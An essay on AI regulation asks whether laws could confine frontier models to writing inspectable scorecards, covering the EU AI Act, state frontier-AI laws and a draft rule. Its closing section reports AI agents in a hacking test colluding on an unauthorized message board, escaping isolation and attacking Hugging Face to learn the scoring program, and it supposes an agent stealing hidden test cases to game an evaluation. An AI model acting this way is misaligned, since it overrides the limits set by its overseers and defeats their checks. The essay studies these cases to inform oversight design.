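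A better test of Rudin's rule would be to hide the same error in a points table and in a set of boosted trees with Shapley plots, then give each trained examiner one of the two for a week. If examiners found the error more often in the points table, that would be a reason to prefer the table even if its predictions were slightly worse. Case histories from people who build interpretable models are weaker evidence, because we rarely hear about errors that nobody found.

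### Who searches, and what counts as equal?

Rudin puts the burden of looking for a simple model that does as well on the company that sells the black box. The company has the data and staff to do this, but it benefits if the search fails. It could spend an afternoon on one old method and report a poor result. Rudin hopes that fear of criticism would prevent this, but critics usually can't look for a better simple model because they don't have the company's loan or medical records. A regulator could give approved outside teams secure access to the data, or fund a contest like FICO's. Either would be more convincing than the company's own search, though the public or the company would have to pay for it.

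With 20 factors and whole-number points from −10 to 10 for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible points tables, too many for any search to try them all. Software such as CORELS can sometimes prove that no better model exists within a defined class, and a law could require such a proof for, say, points tables based on 20 listed factors. But the proof would not cover a useful factor that nobody had thought to include, and in the New York project better data mattered more than a better method.

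Testing just one method would not be enough either. Billa and colleagues tried 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data were little help in choosing one. Methods designed to produce very short models took much longer to train.

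"The same level of performance" is also hard to define. Suppose a company tests a black box and a points table on 1,000 people, and the two disagree on 100 of them. The black box is right on 55 of those and the points table on 45, so the black box is one percentage point more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. In a test of 100,000 people with the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap. If the law treated models as equal unless a test showed otherwise, a large bank could keep its black box, but a small bank with the same gap could not.

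A fixed tolerance would avoid this problem. For example, the law could ban a black box unless it was at least one percentage point more accurate than the best simple model. Legislators would then decide openly how many extra mistakes to accept in return for a readable model, and the answer could reasonably differ between loans and cancer tests. They would also have to consider who is harmed by the mistakes. If a simple model is equally accurate for 90% of people but 8 points worse for the other 10%, the average gap is only 0.8 points, and the law would still ban the black box.

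The comparison can also go out of date. In November 2026, a month after *TabAbax*'s snapshot, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) described a TabArena ranking with 109 entries and LimiX-2-1016 in first place. A lender that had to use a scorecard in 2025 because the scorecard matched the best boosted trees might be able to justify a black box a year later. Conversely, a hospital could install a neural network before a researcher found an equally good points table. Rudin's proposal does not specify whether the hospital would then have to remove the network, or how long it would have.

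## 2023–2026: whether such laws could confine frontier AI to building inspectable models

Rudin's rule would require a company to compare an opaque model with a readable one. A frontier model could instead write the readable model and then take no part in the decisions. The EU and three US states have passed laws on frontier models since 2024, but none requires that arrangement.

### What the frontier laws require

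The EU AI Act has separate rules for models, such as the trained network behind a chatbot, and for systems, which are finished products that use a model, such as a bank's loan software. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" (harms to health, safety, rights or society that could spread widely) and report serious incidents, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

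One way to comply with the EU AI Act is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires companies to keep systemic risks "acceptable", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). From August 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can still satisfy these rules with a model that nobody can interpret.

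The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems". If a bank builds loan software on a frontier model, the software comes under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. An EU ban on frontier models in loan decisions would therefore fit better among those rules than in the chapter.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. An analysis for the California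 State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk of a frontier model wrongly refusing 100,000 loans would not meet this definition, however much the applicants lost.

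New York legislators at first passed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped the ban and largely follows California's law. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

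Even the original ban depended on how dangerous a model was, not on whether anyone could inspect how it worked. The Act also counted smaller models trained on a frontier model's output as frontier models only if they had similar abilities and cost more than $5 million in computing. A scorecard written by a frontier model would have met neither condition.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must see unredacted documents, report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)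 describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the auditor verifies the company's conduct, and the law doesn't require that anyone be able to follow the model's calculations.

Earlier drafts and pending bills do not change this. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. A bill in the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

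### Proposals that go further

The best-known case for seeing inside frontier models is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells such models. He writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, such as mortgage assessments, which the law requires to be explainable.

Amodei's claim is roughly right for a language model that reads a whole mortgage file, but too broad as a description of US law. Lenders can use boosted-tree models and try to produce the legally required reasons from them, although the CFPB had not yet withdrawn its warning about unexplainable algorithms when Amodei wrote.

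Amodei wants to make the frontier model itself understandable by working out what its internal calculations do. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that represent recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. In one experiment, researchers planted a flaw in a model and asked several teams to find it. More than one team found it, and some of those teams used methods for studying the model's internal calculations.

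He opposes making such checks compulsory for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. California's list of required topics covers safety practices but doesn't mention interpretability.

Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This would help a company decide whether to release a model, but it might not do much for someone who was refused a loan, because a test that finds a general tendency to deceive does not explain why one application failed.

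In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro came closer to the idea of using AI only as a builder. They proposed that powerful AI should write programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs meet stated requirements. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short, trusted program can check it, so people need not trust the AI that found it. For a loan program, one requirement might be that removing a missed payment never lowers anyone's score. The proof would cover every possible applicant, including kinds no tester had thought of.

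But a proof would cover only the requirements somebody had written down. A program could provably treat missed payments correctly and still refuse everyone whose income record was missing.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, did this automatically for small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Their software produced working programs for 32 of 62 tasks, compared with 30 for GPT-4. Those tasks have exact answers, whereas nobody can write down the correct rule for who will repay a loan. A proof could therefore show that a loan program has certain properties, but not that its predictions are right.

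### A draft rule

None of these proposals specifies how to keep a frontier model out of a particular decision. A law that did would need at least the following six rules. The numbers in them are illustrative.

1. **Decisions covered:** Lenders may refuse or price consumer credit, and public bodies may grant, cut or stop a benefit, only by using an approved model or a person's own judgement. A model takes part in a decision if its output settles the result or narrows the choices that a person considers.
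2. **Object approved:** The authority approves one file that turns recorded facts into a result, with a definition of each fact and of how staff obtain it.
3. **Readability:** The authority hides ten errors in a copy of the model. Two trained examiners who did not build it must each find and explain at least eight within a week.
4. **Run time:** Nobody may run a frontier model, or any other unapproved model, on a person's file to help decide the case.
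5. **Version checks:** Every decision record includes a hash of the approved file, as in casino inspections.
6. **Changes:** Any change to the file requires new approval. A lender that discovers an error must stop using the file at once and may return to an earlier approved version.

In a simpler readability test, examiners would work out a few results by hand. But the collision-avoidance flowchart that took 1.5 million lines of code might pass, because each case follows only a short path through it. Examiners would have to understand much more of the model to find hidden errors, such as a reversed sign, a penalty for missing data or an input that reveals what a doctor already suspects. A limit on length would be easier to enforce, but developers could meet it by packing a complicated formula into each line.

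The test has its own weakness, because examiners may be good at finding the kinds of error the authority thinks to plant but poor at finding others.

The authority should also test the model on past cases that its builder has never seen. A frontier model could write 1,000 scorecards overnight. Suppose each misjudges about 20% of people, their mistakes are unrelated, and the builder tries them all on the same 1,000 past borrowers. The best scorecard will probably misjudge only about 16% of those borrowers, by luck, but it will misjudge about 20% of new ones. Real scorecards would share many mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but nobody could detect it by reading the winning scorecard.

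### A lending scorecard

Lending suits the draft rule fairly well because much of the data is already in columns with meaningful names. A frontier model could read the definitions and propose a table of factors and groups. Ordinary regression could then use past loans to set the points, as it does for insurance multipliers.

The evidence that language models can help build inspectable models is encouraging but limited. In the CLIPPER experiment, a cheap language model wrote slightly more accurate rules than an older search method did from the same small samples. In *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) gave GPT-4 descriptions of 14 datasets. It wrote code for new columns, such as the ratio of two existing ones, and gave a reason for each. The software kept only the columns that improved predictions. The average score for ranking cases correctly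 rose from 0.798 to 0.822, on a scale where guessing gets 0.50.

People could read those new columns, but a black-box network made the predictions, so the result doesn't show how much they would improve a scorecard. Neither experiment used one of the strongest models of 2026 to build a scorecard from a lender's own applications. A lender using such a scorecard would probably still lose some accuracy compared with the best black-box models for tabular data.

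Legislators could estimate that loss in dollars. In an invented example, a lender approves 8,000 loans, and 5% default if it chooses borrowers with a black box, compared with 5.4% if it uses the scorecard. At $5,000 each, the 32 extra defaults would cost the lender $160,000, or $20 per loan. Many people might accept that for a decision they could check, though a lender with thin profits might not. A real test would also have to count the good borrowers rejected under either model.

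In return, the examiner can question each line of the scorecard. Suppose the draft takes 15 points from anyone who applied between midnight and 5 a.m. The examiner might ask whether this penalises nurses and other shift workers, then strike out the line and have the builder recalculate the rest. A boosted-tree model could spread the same pattern over hundreds of branches.

A short table also leaves a faulty or malicious builder little room to hide anything. A table with fifteen factors and four groups per factor has only 60 point values. A program of several thousand lines could much more easily hide, for example, a condition that approves anyone with a particular combination of dates in their file.

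Rule 4 would cause a practical problem, though, because lenders commonly use opaque models to detect fraud, and a fraud alert can lead to a refusal. If legislators exempted these checks, a lender could relabel part of its credit model as a fraud check.

### Benefit letters and medical notes

A points table is much less useful when the important facts are in free text. Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, already uses a short public table. A person who can walk more than 50 metres but no more than 200 gets 4 points for moving around. Someone who can walk more than 20 metres unaided but no more than 50 gets 8, enough for the lower rate of the benefit's mobility part.

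Suppose a claimant writes that on a good day she can get to the corner shop, but then has to lie down until evening. The table cannot convert that into a distance, so somebody has to judge how far away the shop is, how often she has good days and whether a walk counts if it exhausts her. Once that person has chosen 4 or 8 points, the points only need to be added up. Claimants have won most of the appeals that reached a tribunal hearing, so human assessors often get this judgement wrong too.

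A public body could divide the work in several ways:

| Who or what reads the letter? | What decides the claim? | Allowed under the draft rule? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker | The points table | Yes | Takes staff time, and caseworkers misread letters |
| Word-matching rules that a frontier model wrote in advance | The points table | Yes, if examiners can read the rules | Misses unexpected wording |
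| A frontier model, with a caseworker confirming each fact | The points table | No, without an exception | The caseworker may confirm facts without checking |
| A frontier model | The frontier model | No | Nobody can follow how it decided |

In 2001 Chapman and colleagues tested a simple word-matching method for recognising when a doctor's note rules out a finding, as in "denies chest pain". It identified 77.8% of the findings that doctors had ruled out, and 84.5% of those it marked as ruled out were marked correctly. A frontier model could probably write better rules, but each addition would make them harder to read, and doctors would still use phrases that the rules did not cover.

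*CHiLL* (McInerney et al., 2023) instead used a language model to answer experts' questions about each patient's records, then fed the answers into a simple linear model for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The linear model did about as well as one that used reference versions of the same facts. People could read its formula, but the language model had to run for every patient, so rule 4 would forbid the method.

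There is a good argument for allowing it in some cases. Whether a patient takes a particular drug has a right answer that a person can look up, unlike a risk score. If the model must quote the sentence it relied on, a caseworker can check the fact and the patient can dispute it. An auditor who checked 500 such facts and found 10 wrong could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 1% and 4%.

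That argument does not apply to how far the claimant can walk, because two careful readers of her letter might disagree. If a model chooses between 4 and 8 points, it has nearly made the decision, even though the points are then added using a public table. An exception could therefore cover only facts on which independent readers almost always agree, perhaps in 98% of a test sample. It would help with drug names and dates of birth, but much less with the judgements that take caseworkers the most time.

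### Ways around the rule

Companies could abuse an exception that let frontier models read text. A lender could define a "fact" called financial stability, have a frontier model score it from 0 to 10 and give it most of the points in an otherwise readable table. Insurers' tables already include secret credit scores in much the same way. A test of whether independent readers agree on the financial stability score would exclude it, but only if the authority applied the test to every input.

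A lender could also have a frontier model write a new ten-line program for each applicant. Every program would be easy to read, and none would call the frontier model. But the model would in effect decide each application by choosing the program. A law that only required "a readable program" would allow this, while Rule 6 prevents it by requiring approval for every change.

Copying a model's advice is harder to detect and prevent. A loan officer could paste an application into a chatbot, read its recommendation and write the refusal in her own words. The draft rule forbids this, but the lender's records might not show it. An employer can block chatbots on office computers, but not on an employee's phone. Where the law permits staff to consult a model, an authority could insert some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the staff reject. The experiments with doctors suggest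 that staff would often accept them.

Many people also use general assistants on their own, with no institution such as a lender or hospital to regulate. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her chest pain needs a doctor may stay at home because of the answer, and the developer may never have listed medical advice as a use. California's law requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Legislators could go further and require developers to prohibit certain uses and enforce the prohibition, but a chatbot that refused every question about chest pain could also do harm.

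The definitions in the latest US banking guidance and the EU AI Act may also exclude some simple rules or scorecards that a frontier model could write. A new law would work better if it covered whatever determines the result, regardless of the technology.

### How far the precedents carry

Supporters of the draft rule can point out that most of its parts already exist in some law. Gambling regulators check software versions, insurance regulators read rate tables, and France's constitutional court requires officials to validate changes to an algorithm that decides alone. In each field, the task is narrow, someone already has the job of supervising it, and there is one identifiable artifact to examine. ACAS X even separates the optimizer that builds a table from the table that aircraft use.

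Frontier AI also weakens an older objection to interpretable models, that they take more work to build. If a lender can try thousands of designs with little effort, it has less excuse for not looking for an interpretable one. A regulator could run its own search rather than rely on the lender's claim that no good scorecard exists.

But each of these laws is a precedent for only one part of the draft rule, and none requires lenders, insurers or hospitals to use a model that people can read in full. SCHUFA, for example, could have complied without simplifying its score. The draft rule would therefore go well beyond existing law, even in lending.

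The comparison does not hold for most other uses of frontier AI. A company may use one model to write software, answer customers and summarise contracts. Nobody can list the possible inputs or write a points table that does these tasks, so even Rudin's rule would allow the opaque model. There is also no obvious authority to approve such a model. An insurance regulator knows what a rate table is for, but no single agency could judge every task people give to a general assistant.

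The older laws are a reasonable basis for a rule about a few decisions that depend mainly on structured records, but they offer little support for a general requirement that frontier AI only build inspectable models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

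The draft rule would not have applied, because no lender or public body was using the agents to decide anyone's case. There was therefore no decision model to approve and no applicant who could ask for reasons.

Frontier laws come closer, because California's already requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But duties to report incidents can be narrow. New York's amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers incidents that cause death or injury, or in which a catastrophic risk leads to harm. The attack is not known to have injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The law also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to undermine its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to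 provoke such behaviour. It is debatable whether a secret message board in a hacking test qualifies.

The repealed version of New York's law was broader. It would have required a report if a model acted without a user's request, or if important controls failed, as long as the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The attack also matters at the design stage, where the draft rule would put frontier models. An agent told to build the most accurate scorecard would know that an authority was going to test the scorecard on hidden cases. If the agent obtained those cases, it could fit the scorecard to them, and an examiner reading the scorecard might see nothing wrong. The authority would therefore have to keep its test cases on computers the agent could not reach, and the lender would have to restrict the agent's access to customer records and the internet.
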